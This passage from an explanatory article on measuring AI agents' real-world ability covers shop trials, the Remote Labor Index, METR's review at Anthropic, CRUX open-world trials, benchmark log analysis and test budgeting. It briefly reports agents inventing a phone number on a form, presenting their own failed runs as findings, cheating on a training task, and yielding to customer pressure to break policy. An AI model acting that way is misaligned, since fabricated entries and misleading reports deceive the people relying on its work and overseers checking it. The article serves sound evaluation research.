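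A company that replaces the person also saves the checking time, but half of the work then reaches customers with something wrong. A buyer can't predict how much an agent will help without knowing how long its work takes to check, which benchmarks seldom measure. Predicting whether the agent can replace someone requires knowing how often it fails unsupervised and how much damage those failures do.

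### The same shop in simulation and in an office

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in long-running businesses, has given agents the same job in simulation and in reality. In its Vending-Bench simulation, an agent runs a vending machine by ordering stock from suppliers, setting prices and paying a daily fee. Simulated customers buy more or less depending on the price. When Andon Labs released the benchmark in 2025, even the models that usually made a profit had some bad runs in which they misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or got stuck in irrelevant loops from which they rarely recovered.

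In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, which Andon Labs helped to run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The shop lost money, and employees talked Claude into selling tungsten cubes at a large loss. At one point, Claude also claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

Anthropic's second report on *Project Vend* (December 2025) describes a more successful period, in which the business expanded to New York and London and losing weeks became rare. Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5 ran the business. The agent could now see what it had paid for each item and take payment before placing an order. Anthropic also made it check costs and delivery times before quoting a price, which was among the most useful changes.

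A second agent, acting as chief executive, was less useful. Discounts fell by about 80% after Anthropic added it, but it tripled the number of refunds and approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic thinks the business may have become profitable in spite of the agent.

The failures in the shop came from several sources, and only some of them were present in the simulation:

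| Failure in the shop | Source | Similar failure in Vending-Bench? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent claimed to be human, and later two agents chatted all night about "eternal transcendence" | Running for a long time | Yes, in runs that drifted into irrelevant loops |
| The agent promised unrealistic delivery times | Suppliers and planning | Partly, in misread delivery schedules |
| The agent sold goods at a loss after employees pressed it for deals | Real customers | No, because customers only reacted to prices |
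| The agents were ready to sign a contract that fixed the price of onions months ahead, which US law forbids | Real money and law | No |
| The agent tried to hire an employee as a security officer for less than California's minimum wage | Real staff and law | No |
| The agent believed an unsupported claim about a staff vote and announced that an employee was now chief executive | Real staff | No |

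The simulation was therefore a useful warning that agents can lose track of a long job, but it didn't show that people would take advantage of them. A designer could add pushy customers to a later version and might even think to include a rigged vote, but hardly any designer would think to include onion futures.

The shop's profits don't show how much better the newer models were, because Anthropic also changed the tools and instructions during the same period. Anthropic says it also helped that its employees, who were the shop's customers, had begun to tire of pressing for discounts. The simulation was too gentle, but the real trial may have been harsher than normal use, because an ordinary office would probably have fewer customers who enjoy trying to break the shop.

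### The Remote Labor Index

A single shop can't provide a success rate, so the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and the data company Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index from 240 finished projects that clients had paid freelancers to do. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page, the projects cover 23 fields, including architecture, video animation and data analysis, and represent over 6,000 hours of work. The median project took a person 11.5 hours.

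In one project, the client wants an engagement ring redesigned with a different stone, and asks for a 3D model and realistic pictures in two colours of gold. The agent gets the client's brief and files. People compare its work with the freelancer's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects in which the agent's work is at least as good as the freelancer's.

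The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, published in July 2026, reports results for three newer models alongside earlier ones. The last column shows each rate as a number of projects.

| Agent | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.25% | 3 |
| Grok 4 | 2.08% | 5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.50% | 6 |
| Manus 1.6 Max | 2.92% | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% | 10 |
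| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

Fable 5's lead is too large to be luck, but the five-project gap between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 could easily be luck. The first figure published for Fable 5, 16.1%, was based on 218 projects because US export controls had interrupted the evaluation. 凤凰网 reported that the rate would have been 14.6% even if Fable 5 had failed all the remaining projects.

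Better models explain only part of the rise. The three newest agents had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticised each draft until it approved the work or the budget ran out. The budget was $150 per project for Fable 5, which costs more to use, and $50 for the other two. The testers would have to run an older model with the same support to find out how much the newer models contributed.

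The human judges were essential. The Center for AI Safety also built an AI judge and adjusted it to match people's verdicts on four earlier agents, which had a combined automation rate of 3.3%. On the new models, the AI judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, more than twice the rates at which people accepted it. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but its 3D model was malformed. A judge has to open the 3D model in the right program to notice this, and AI agents are still weak at operating such programs.

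Success on the index also didn't fall as projects got longer. Agents needed only minutes to finish some coding and digital art projects that would take a person hours, but they failed at jobs a person could do faster, such as transcribing music. A company therefore can't use METR's time horizons to predict which freelance jobs an agent will complete.

The index is closer to real use than most benchmarks, but its projects are self-contained, and the agent never gets a client's comments on a draft.

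### What Anthropic's internal records added

The companies that develop agents have far better records of real use than outsiders, because their own staff use the agents every day. METR studied such records at Anthropic from August to October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's staff interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and AI use. An earlier Anthropic risk report had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR (2026) considered weak evidence because of its small sample and the framing of its questions.

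METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If so, progress without AI's help would have been only about 1.2 times as fast as before.

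Internal records improved this estimate by including models that Anthropic hadn't released. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), adding these models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, and someone who looked only at the public models could have mistaken the acceleration for a single jump.

METR could also compare what Anthropic published with what the company knew. In August, Anthropic publicly reported that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of that report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models was low in July, but finds it plausible that the models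 had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and describe the kinds of evidence that were missing, such as estimates of progress in algorithms and details of possible bottlenecks. Readers can therefore see how much METR's judgement depends on secret evidence, but they can't tell whether they would interpret that evidence the same way.

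METR wanted to know how much AI was helping with research, but even with its access, it measured the results of that research largely by the new models' benchmark scores. If Anthropic had become better at training models for such tests, the scores would have exaggerated the progress in research. METR says the link between these scores and broader real-world ability is uncertain. News reports often left this out. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), for example, says simply that Anthropic is developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year ago.

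### Have newer models closed the gaps?

Results in real work have clearly improved. The developers who were slowed down by AI in early 2025 were probably faster with it by the end of that year, and the best score on the Remote Labor Index rose sixfold in about eight months. At Epoch AI, Hong and colleagues removed a basic charting task from their evaluation because Fable 5.1 now usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try. Staff have partly automated charting in their daily work.

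But benchmark scores rose during the same period, so better results in use don't necessarily mean the scores have become more accurate. The AI judge on the Remote Labor Index was about right for the older models and wrong by a factor of two to three for the newer ones. As models improve, they may produce work that looks finished before they can actually finish it, and a weak grader is most likely to miss the difference.

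The leading models' work at Epoch had faults of this kind, and Epoch would have rejected or revised it on every task if an employee had submitted it. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models but allowed them so little text that 22% of the runs couldn't produce an answer. It then presented these failures as a finding about the models, which a reader who saw only the write-up could easily have believed.

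### Ranking agents, estimating success rates and forecasting economic effects

Inexpensive scoring is reasonably useful for ranking agents when the differences between them are large. The AI judge on the Remote Labor Index badly overestimated the newer models, but its ranking still had a correlation of 0.90 with the human ranking. This shows that two ways of grading the same work rank agents similarly, but it is weaker evidence that a benchmark in one field can rank agents for work in another.

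METR's maintainer reviews showed that a benchmark score can be far from an agent's success rate at work. A correction for this gap may stop working for later agents, as happened with the one built into the AI judge, which worked for four agents and failed for the next two. A company that needs a success rate must still have people review a sample of the agent's work on the company's own jobs.

Economic effects are the hardest to predict, partly because much work has no suitable benchmark. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* matched 29 current benchmarks to US occupations and found that only 208 of 923 occupations had at least one task with five or more test questions. Success in one field can also be a poor guide to performance in others. Epoch AI points out that if researchers had measured time horizons with chess, computers of the early 1990s would have seemed capable of work lasting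 hours or days.

An agent that can do a task may still not take it over. In Epoch AI's example, a model can write a good email reply in seconds but may lack information such as whether the recipient wants the job on offer or what two colleagues agreed over lunch. Cost also matters. Projects in the Remote Labor Index were worth about $600 each on average. If Fable 5 had spent its full $150 budget on every project, each acceptable result would have cost about $950, and the client would still have had to pay someone to identify the acceptable ones. The true cost was probably lower, since most projects didn't use the whole budget.

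Clients may also change what they ask for. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, found that demand for freelance work was shifting and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more work. An automation rate of 15.8% therefore doesn't mean that freelancers will lose 15.8% of their income.

Low scores are no safer as a basis for forecasts. In June 2026, when the best agent on the Remote Labor Index scored 4.17%, a Scale AI researcher who worked on the index said in Human Resources Director's *Your AI agent isn't as capable as you think, research finds* (2026) that she "wouldn't expect to see a rapid jump". The next month's results were almost four times as high. She had also advised companies to use agents to assist people, estimating that a 30-minute task might take 10 minutes with an agent's help. That advice didn't depend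 on agents finishing whole projects alone, so a sudden change in the score was less likely to undermine it.

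## What do a few real-world trials show, and what do they give up?

An evaluator who wants earlier warning of such jumps can give a strong agent one difficult real-world task, spend generously on it and study everything the agent does. In May 2026 Kapoor and colleagues called this approach open-world evaluation and introduced CRUX, a project that runs such trials regularly. They want to learn what the best agents can do under favourable conditions, because the same ability may soon be cheap and widespread.

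### From single questions to live trials

Kapoor and colleagues place tests on a five-step scale. The first step is asking a model single questions, and the second is open-ended conversation. The third is benchmarks that record only whether an agent completed each task. In the fourth, testers also read the records of what the agent did. The fifth is open-world evaluation.

The steps overlap. GDPval resembles an open-world evaluation when professionals grade the work by hand, but the AI-graded version, GDPval-AA, is much more like an ordinary benchmark.

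To decide whether a test is an open-world evaluation, Kapoor and colleagues look at five dimensions, none of which is decisive alone. τ-bench and two of the trials compare as follows:

| Dimension | τ-bench | App Store trial | C compiler trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness: does the agent deal with live users or services? | No | Yes | No |
| Complexity and duration | One conversation | Ten days, mostly waiting | Two weeks |
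| Number of tasks | 165 | 1 | 1 |
| May people help with incidental obstacles? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Main method of evaluation | A program checks the result | Close study of the agent's work | Close study of the agents' work |

The compiler trial counts even though the agents worked in a closed environment. Anthropic used agents to find security flaws in the Firefox browser, which was a real setting, but the main purpose was to fix the flaws. Kapoor and colleagues count such projects only if somebody systematically and publicly documents the agent's part.

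### The App Store trial

By early 2026, plenty of evidence showed that agents could write software, but much less showed that they could handle the paperwork of releasing it. For the first CRUX trial, Kapoor and colleagues therefore asked an agent for a simple iPhone app. The hard part was Apple's submission process, which required the agent to set up signing certificates, prepare screenshots, put a privacy policy online and fill in compliance forms.

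The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 with OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold. It had almost complete control of a virtual Mac, as well as email, code-hosting and Apple developer accounts. Setting this up took about eight hours of staff time and $50. The researchers also did two dry runs, which stopped before submission to avoid burdening Apple's reviewers. They told the agent it was in a test. They also told it that they would count avoidable requests for help, but that it could freely ask for help with obstacles such as CAPTCHAs.

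In about 45 minutes, the agent built a breathing-exercise app, published the privacy policy, completed the forms and submitted everything. Apple approved the app ten days later.

People intervened five times. Once they restarted OpenClaw after it crashed, and three times they completed steps that Apple reserves for a person, such as confirming a login or approving the public release. Only the remaining intervention was avoidable. The agent could not find the developer credentials that the researchers had given it, and asked for help. After a team member suggested reusing them, it found a stored access key and continued without logging in. It had the skills for the job but had lost track of the credentials during a long task.

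Judged only by its outcome, the trial was a success. But the logs of the agent's actions and reasoning showed that, although it had asked for help with the credentials, it made up the phone number for Apple's form, using one reserved for fiction. The researchers suspect they encouraged this by saying they would count requests for help. They found the number only when they reviewed the logs later, so they recommend having a second agent watch for such actions during the run.

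According to the logs, the agent also cut its own costs without being asked. The researchers had set it to check for news from Apple every five minutes, which at one point cost $35 an hour. Partway through the wait, the agent handed the checks to subagents (helper agents it can start itself) and switched to shorter daily notes, and the cost fell to $3 an hour. Even so, waiting accounted for all but $25 of the trial's $1,000.

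The published app has a sound switch that does nothing, and its App Store screenshot has formatting errors. Apple's quality standard for approval is evidently low. Apple's reviewers also raised no substantial objections, so the trial didn't test how the agent would respond to a rejection.

### What one success proves

One success in one attempt is very weak evidence of how often an agent succeeds. An agent with a 5% success rate has a 5% chance of succeeding on its only attempt, so at 95% confidence the result rules out only rates below 5%. Two successes out of two would rule out rates below about 22%, because 0.22 × 0.22 is about 0.05. Ten out of ten would rule out rates below 74%.

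Even the 5% figure depends on people publishing their failures. If 20 teams each try a task that agents complete 3% of the time, there is a 46% chance that at least one team succeeds, and readers may never hear about the teams that failed.

But even a 5% success rate could cause Apple trouble. Suppose a spammer has agents build and submit 1,000 apps at $25 each, and Apple publishes 5% of them. The spammer gets 50 published apps for $25,000, or $500 each. Checking on the reviews would add to the cost, though the agents could check less often than every five minutes, and Apple might block the accounts. Kapoor and colleagues told Apple about their result four weeks before publishing it, which gave the company some time to prepare. A business that wants an agent to release its own apps needs nearly every attempt to work, so one success isn't enough to show that it can rely on the agent.

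### The dispute over the C compiler

In February 2026 Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic had a team of Claude agents write a compiler for the programming language C from scratch. A compiler turns code into instructions a processor can run. This one could compile the core of the Linux operating system and the game Doom, and it passed 99% of a standard set of compiler tests.

Kapoor and colleagues describe polarised reactions to the compiler. Enthusiasts saw months of expert engineering compressed into days, while critics compared it with what a competent compiler engineer would produce. The code it produced was less efficient than that of GCC, a widely used free compiler, even with GCC's optimisations switched off. Once the compiler reached around 100,000 lines of code, repairs began to break things that had worked. The first entry on the project's public list of problems is titled "Hello world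 does not compile", referring to the tiny program that beginners traditionally write first.

The two sides were mostly judging different things. The trial is strong evidence that agents can make progress for days on a well-specified job, but much weaker evidence that they can produce software other people would want to use and maintain. Kapoor and colleagues say the confusion arose because nobody clearly stated what the trial was meant to measure, and they advise testers to say what conclusions a success would support. For a software company, the most useful result may be the trouble at 100,000 lines, which the 99% pass rate doesn't reflect. It suggests where an agent's work might start to need closer supervision.

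### A later trial with open-ended research

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran a later CRUX trial, reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, on work that no program could grade. They gave an agent the central question from each of two unpublished AI papers and asked it to write its own paper on each question. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect that a model's input data have changed. An author of each original paper then graded the agent's version as a conference submission. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation. The agent can't look up the answer, and the grader has already spent months on the question.

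Both agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 with OpenClaw. Each had six days, $3,000 for its running costs, and computing power for experiments. The authors gave the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both of which meant rejection. In one run, the agent tried a few methods that failed and concluded that no such method could work. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this "a huge leap".

The agents did the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments. Before seeing any results, nine of 11 collaborators had wrongly predicted that the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. The agents' research judgement was much weaker. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. An AI reviewer never accepted a draft over some fifteen rounds of revision, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats rather than trying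 a new approach. Both agents finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

Two failures, like one success, are weak evidence about a success rate. At 95% confidence, they rule out only rates above 78%. The case against the agents therefore rests on how they failed, and their scaffold, OpenClaw, may be to blame for that. A fault in OpenClaw forced 14 restarts in one run and five in the other, and the agent lost some of its accumulated context each time. To check, the researchers repeated one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol and Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. This agent spent its whole budget in just over two days but, like the earlier agents, relied on undersized experiments and produced nothing new. OpenClaw is therefore unlikely to be the main explanation.

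The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have favoured their own approach to the question. The core CRUX team also discloses that some of its members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into runaway superintelligence. Neither bias explains why both papers broke the conference's page limit, which would have led to rejection without review. The results are also somewhat dated, because newer models have since appeared. Even at the time, Kirgis and colleagues could not test the strongest model, because Anthropic had limited Claude Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research.

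Kirgis and colleagues contrast this failure with the success in the App Store and suggest that agents struggle with some open-ended research in a way they don't with engineering. That is plausible, but the two trials also had very different graders. Apple accepted an app with a switch that didn't work, while the research papers were judged by people who knew the questions better than almost anyone. A demanding app designer might have rejected the app too.

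### What evaluators lose

Nobody can repeat the App Store trial exactly, because Apple has known about it since before publication and may have changed how it reviews apps. A future agent could also find a description of the trial online. Kapoor and colleagues published the logs, so others can check the analysis, but they can't check whether a second run would have gone the same way.

Comparing agents would be expensive. Suppose one agent gets its app published 70% of the time and another 50%. A tester would need about 90 runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At $1,000 a run, the comparison would cost $180,000, and it would involve submitting 180 breathing-exercise apps to Apple. If the tester ran each agent only once, the weaker one would do at least as well 65% of the time.

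It can also be unclear whether the agent succeeded at all. Kapoor and colleagues treated the OpenClaw crash as an infrastructure problem rather than a failure by the agent, which they acknowledge was a judgement call. Human help makes success even harder to judge. In another trial they surveyed, Dimitris Papailiopoulos and colleagues asked two coding agents to train an AI model to work as a general-purpose computer. Both agents failed and cheated when working without help, but one succeeded with human guidance. A headline saying that an agent had trained a computer would leave out the person who made it possible. Kapoor and colleagues recommend recording when, why and how people step in, so that readers can judge for themselves.

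Changes in an agent's environment can look like gains in capability. An agent that publishes an app next year may be more capable than Opus 4.6, or it may have found better instructions online.

### The case for benchmarks

These losses matter because standardised tests have contributed a great deal to AI. Kapoor and colleagues cite the statistician David Donoho, who argued in *50 Years of Data Science* (2017) that such shared tests were the "secret sauce" behind the success of machine learning. A shared test lets researchers who have never met work on the same problem and see whose method does better. A student can try a new idea overnight, compare the result with the best published score, and lose only a day if the idea fails. An open-world evaluation doesn't offer this, because each trial is different and a single run may cost more than the student can afford.

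Kapoor and colleagues accept this argument and present their trials as a complement to benchmarks. They deliberately give up standardisation because they think it is partly why benchmarks are a poor guide to the most advanced abilities. They still see uses for benchmarks that the best agents have nearly mastered, such as measuring how cheaply and consistently agents do the tasks.

The reply is convincing because the two methods answer different questions. Donoho's argument is about how a research field improves its methods, which requires many comparisons that are easy to run. Apple needed to know whether an agent could get through its review process at all, and one run was enough to answer that. Using separate methods works less well for a company choosing between two agents for a long and messy job. A benchmark can rank the agents but may leave out what makes the job hard, and a single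 trial that includes the hard parts can't produce a ranking.

Kapoor and colleagues also argue that a real setting can eventually be cheaper than a convincing replica, because as agents improve, designers have to build more elaborate environments to challenge them and prevent cheating. They cite the move from simulated shops to real ones in *Project Vend*. This is a fair point about the cost of building a test, but a replica's cost per run falls as people reuse it, while every new trial in a real shop needs real customers and supervision.

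### Reading the logs of a benchmark

Reading a benchmark's logs lets testers study agents' behaviour in some of the detail that a trial allows. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines log analysis as the systematic study of what an agent received, did and produced. The evaluator first decides what to look for, such as cheating or unfair grading, and checks that the logs contain enough information to judge it. Without the agent's full instructions, for example, nobody can tell whether a shortcut broke the rules. The evaluator then reads some logs, writes a step-by-step rule for recognising the behaviour, has an AI model apply the rule to the rest, and compares a sample of the model's verdicts with human ones. Finally, the evaluator checks whether the behaviour affected the scores, since cheating that occurs almost only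 in failed runs, for instance, hardly inflates them.

Kirgis and colleagues tried this on the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, with logs from 13 models. They looked for tasks that almost every agent failed, especially those where the stronger agents did relatively worse, since that pattern suggests a faulty task. They then used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to judge whether failed runs should have been marked as failures, and checked each task by hand.

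They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the answer key conflicted with the airline policy the agent had to follow. Eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. In one of these, the database had the wrong date for a flight.

Without the faulty tasks, agents' average chance of succeeding in all five runs (pass^5) rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. Kirgis and colleagues say the original test under-elicited performance by nearly 50%, meaning that agents appeared only about half as capable as they were. Since 25 of the 50 tasks were faulty, these averages imply a pass^5 of 1.6% on the faulty ones, as one would expect of tasks that an agent can hardly pass by doing the right thing.

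The corrected figure could still be too high. Because the researchers looked for faults in tasks that agents failed, they may have removed some that were merely hard. A team at Amazon that had independently checked the same benchmark agreed with them on 41 of the 50 tasks, which leaves nine verdicts open to dispute. The AI judges also reviewed only failed runs, so they could not catch undeserved passes, such as those τ-bench gives to agents that do nothing.

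The human check was worth the effort because both models flagged sound tasks as faulty. GPT-5 flagged 35 tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 33, but the researchers disagreed with 12 of GPT-5's flags and nine of Sonnet's. An evaluator who relied on either model alone would have thrown out a good part of the sound tasks, which made up half the benchmark.

The logs also helped distinguish agents with similar scores. In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer pushes the agent to break the airline's policy, for example by granting a forbidden refund. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had about the same pass^5, but GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often. An airline would care about that difference because real customers would soon learn which agent they could persuade to break the rules.

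### When the logs are too long to read

A τ-bench conversation is short enough for a person to read, but Kapoor and colleagues say the logs of a long task can run to hundreds of millions of tokens. A hundred million tokens is roughly 75 million words of English, which would take someone reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day more than 600 days to read. Testers therefore have to rely on AI models for most of the reading, and they can't be sure the models find everything important.

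This brings back some of the problems that log analysis was meant to solve. The AI reader can make mistakes, so someone has to check its work, and having a leading model read very long logs several times is expensive. With a fixed budget, a tester might learn more from extra runs or tasks. Kirgis and colleagues reply that a model can be a poor agent and still a competent reader, because spotting a particular behaviour in a limited stretch of text is far easier than acting sensibly over thousands of steps. They also expect close reading of a few logs to reveal more than spending the same money on more runs.

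Their reply works best for events that appear in one place in the log. A reader can see an invented phone number in the few lines where the agent enters it. In the research trial, no single passage looks wrong in the log of the agent that abandoned its 42-hour plan after five hours. A reader has to connect the plan with a decision made hours later, and a model that reads the log in separate pieces can easily miss the connection. Researchers are working on this problem. *Transect* (2026), a paper on keeping very long runs observable, uses data from the same trial as its case study.

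Readers who find the right passages can still struggle to interpret them. The researchers disagree about whether their agents lacked creativity, showed poor judgement or stuck to an early idea. They also admit that they may have more readily noticed failures they expected. Outsiders can check this only in part. One of the two original papers was not yet public when the results came out, so the team withheld the detailed logs of that run.

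## How should a limited evaluation budget be divided?

Few evaluators can afford to run hundreds of tasks several times, have experts grade the results, read all the logs and then test the agent with real customers. Which of these they should pay for depends on the decision they have to make.

### Matching the test to the decision

A developer checking whether a new model could help somebody make a biological weapon needs a test that is unlikely to understate the model's abilities, because missing one would be the worst mistake. For a shop deciding whether an agent may issue refunds unsupervised, the greater danger is a test that overstates how well the agent works.

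Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes tests designed to avoid understating the model's biological abilities. Anthropic removed safeguards where necessary so that refusals would not hide what the model could do, gave it tools, and improved the instructions after studying its failures. Anthropic also tested versions from several points in training and reported the highest score among them. If a model still does badly with this help, it probably lacks the ability.

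The same approach would mislead the shop. Suppose an agent succeeds in 30% of its attempts. A tester who makes eight attempts and keeps the best will get a success 94% of the time (1 − 0.7⁸). That figure is right for someone worried about attackers, who can also try eight times, as long as the attackers can tell which attempt worked. But the shop's customers get one attempt each, and 70% of them will be left with an unsolved problem.

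Safeguards matter in the same way. In September 2026, Anthropic released the same model in two versions, Claude Mythos 5.1 without safeguards and Claude Fable 5.1 with them. In their system card, Anthropic tests Mythos to learn what the underlying model can do and Fable to learn what ordinary users will get.

A very strict test is better for approving an agent than for ruling out an ability. RealReplicaBench uses all-or-nothing scoring, so an agent that consistently passes it is probably careful. But someone looking for a dangerous ability could easily miss it in an agent that scores zero.

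One of Anthropic's biology tests suits neither purpose. The model has to design DNA fragments that get past the security checks of companies that make DNA to order. Anthropic warns that the automatic grader may reject workable designs and accept unworkable ones, and plans to drop the test.

| Decision | Mistake to avoid | Test conditions | Result that matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule out a dangerous ability | Missing it | No safeguards, best scaffold, many attempts | The best run |
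| Let an agent act unsupervised | Overestimating it | The settings, customers and budget of real use | How often it fails, and how badly |
| Choose between two agents | Ranking them wrongly | The same tasks and conditions for both | The difference between their scores |
| Replace an agent with a new version | Missing a decline | Tasks the old version handled well | New failures |

In its guide to testing agents, Anthropic suggests starting with tasks that an agent mostly fails, because they leave room to measure improvement. Once the agent passes nearly all of them, the team can keep running the same tasks to check that later versions have not become worse.

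A test isn't worth running if none of its possible results would change the decision. Anthropic applies this rule to uplift trials, expensive experiments that measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. It may skip them for models that don't advance the frontier, because the results are unlikely to change its risk assessment. Skipping them is reasonable if the company knows that a model is no more capable than earlier ones, but it has to learn this from cheaper tests, which may have missed something.

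### What better information is worth

When the decision is which agent to use, an evaluator can estimate in money how much a better test is worth. Hiring researchers use a formula known as the Brogden–Cronbach–Gleser model:

gain = validity × money value of one standard deviation in performance × average standardised advantage of the chosen candidate − cost

Validity is the correlation between test scores and job performance. The standardised advantage is how many standard deviations the chosen candidate's test score is above the average. If a company picks the highest scorer of five and scores follow a bell curve, this advantage averages 1.163. Because the test is imperfect, the candidate's advantage in actual performance is smaller, and multiplying by the validity accounts for this. The gain is relative to picking one of the five at random.

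The dollar value is the hardest part to estimate. Suppose a shop handles 100,000 requests a year and loses $20 on each one that goes wrong. If the success rates of the available agents have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, an agent one standard deviation above average has 5,000 fewer failures a year than an average agent. That saves the shop $100,000 a year, or $200,000 if it keeps the agent for two years. A shop a quarter of the size would save $50,000 over the same two years.

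Both shops can choose between a cheap benchmark and a long trial with realistic customers:

| | Cheap test | Expensive test |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Cost of testing all five agents | $1,000 | $50,000 |
| Gain for the large shop ($200,000 per standard deviation) | $68,800 | $89,600 |
| Gain for the small shop ($50,000 per standard deviation) | $16,400 | −$15,100 |

The large shop should pay for the better test, but the small shop would lose money on it. The two tests are equally good value when a standard deviation is worth about $140,000.

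The result depends heavily on the assumed validity. Structured interviews, the most valid of the three hiring methods compared earlier, reach only 0.42. If the expensive test had the same validity, the large shop would gain only about $47,700 from it and should use the cheap one. The expensive test needs a validity of at least 0.51 to be the better choice, so the shop should have some evidence that the test predicts performance before spending $50,000. That evidence must come from agents about as similar to one another as the five on the shortlist, because a correlation across all agents would be too high.

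The formula assumes that the shop will use one of the five agents, but even the best may not be good enough. It is also of little use for testing dangerous abilities, where the risk of a rare disaster matters far more than the average difference between models.

### Checking a cheap grader on a small sample

An evaluator can make an inexpensive test more accurate by adding some expert grading. One way is double sampling, which the statistician Jerzy Neyman described in 1938. To apply it to agents, an evaluator has a program grade the work on all N tasks and experts grade a random sample of n of them. The evaluator uses the sample to learn how the program's grades relate to the experts', then estimates the grades experts would have given on the remaining tasks.

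Suppose a program grades 600 tasks and passes 360 of them, or 60%. Experts grade 30 of the 600, chosen at random. They accept 15 of the 20 that the program passed and none of the 10 that it failed. The program's grades alone give the agent a success rate of 60%, and the experts' grades alone give 50%. But by chance, the program had passed 67% of the tasks in the sample, compared with 60% of all the tasks. Since the experts accepted 75% of the sampled work that the program passed and none of the rest, the best estimate is 0.60 × 0.75, or 45%.

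The variance of such an estimate is approximately

σ² × [(1 − ρ²)/n + ρ²/N]

Here σ² is the variance of the experts' verdicts, and ρ is the correlation between those verdicts and the program's grades. The program's grades account for a share ρ² of the variation in the verdicts, and the evaluator can average that part over all N tasks. The evaluator can average the remaining share, 1 − ρ², over only the n tasks that experts graded.

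For a success rate near 50%, σ² is 0.25. With 30 expert grades and no automatic grades, the standard error is 9.1 percentage points. In the example, ρ is about 0.7, and adding the 600 automatic grades reduces the standard error to 6.7 points. Reaching that with expert grades alone would take about 56 of them. If ρ were 0.3, the standard error would fall only to 8.7 points, about the same reduction as from three more expert grades.

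The formula also helps to divide the budget. Suppose running a task and grading it automatically costs $2, and an expert's verdict costs $200. If the correlation is 0.7, having experts grade about one task in ten gives the most precise result for a given budget. If the correlation is 0.3, the best share is about one in three. A small pilot can give a rough estimate of the correlation before the evaluator commits the rest of the budget.

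Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, applies the same idea to predictions from machine learning. Its simplest version averages all the model's predictions and corrects the result by the average error in the expert-graded sample. This works well only when the model is a good grader. In the example with a correlation of 0.3, the standard error would be about 11 points if the two sets of grades varied equally, which is worse than using the expert grades alone. A later version avoids this by giving the predictions less weight when they are less accurate.

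The experts have to grade a random sample of the agent's own work, including work that the program marked as failing. A correction learned from other agents may not carry over to this one, as happened with the AI judge on the Remote Labor Index.

Double sampling corrects for the grader's errors but not for an unrepresentative set of tasks. If the simulated customers in all 600 tasks are polite, the results won't show how the agent handles angry ones, however many tasks the experts grade. An evaluator who suspects this problem should spend the money on different tasks instead of more grading.

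### Testing in stages

A company can test all the candidate agents cheaply and spend more on those that do well. For the large shop, this could mean cheap screening, then a realistic simulation, then a few live trials and finally a closely watched release.

Suppose the shop gives all five agents the $1,000 test, then gives the two best scorers the expensive test, at $10,000 each. If the errors in the two tests are unrelated, its average gain is about $93,000, slightly more than the $89,600 from giving all five the expensive test. The small shop would gain about $7,600 this way, so it is still better off with the cheap test alone.

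Screening can use a small set of tasks. Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks taken from real failures, such as customer complaints. The pass mark should be lower than the standard for actual use, so that any agent that might be good enough goes on to the next stage. When the aim is to rule out a dangerous ability, a high score is the reason to test further.

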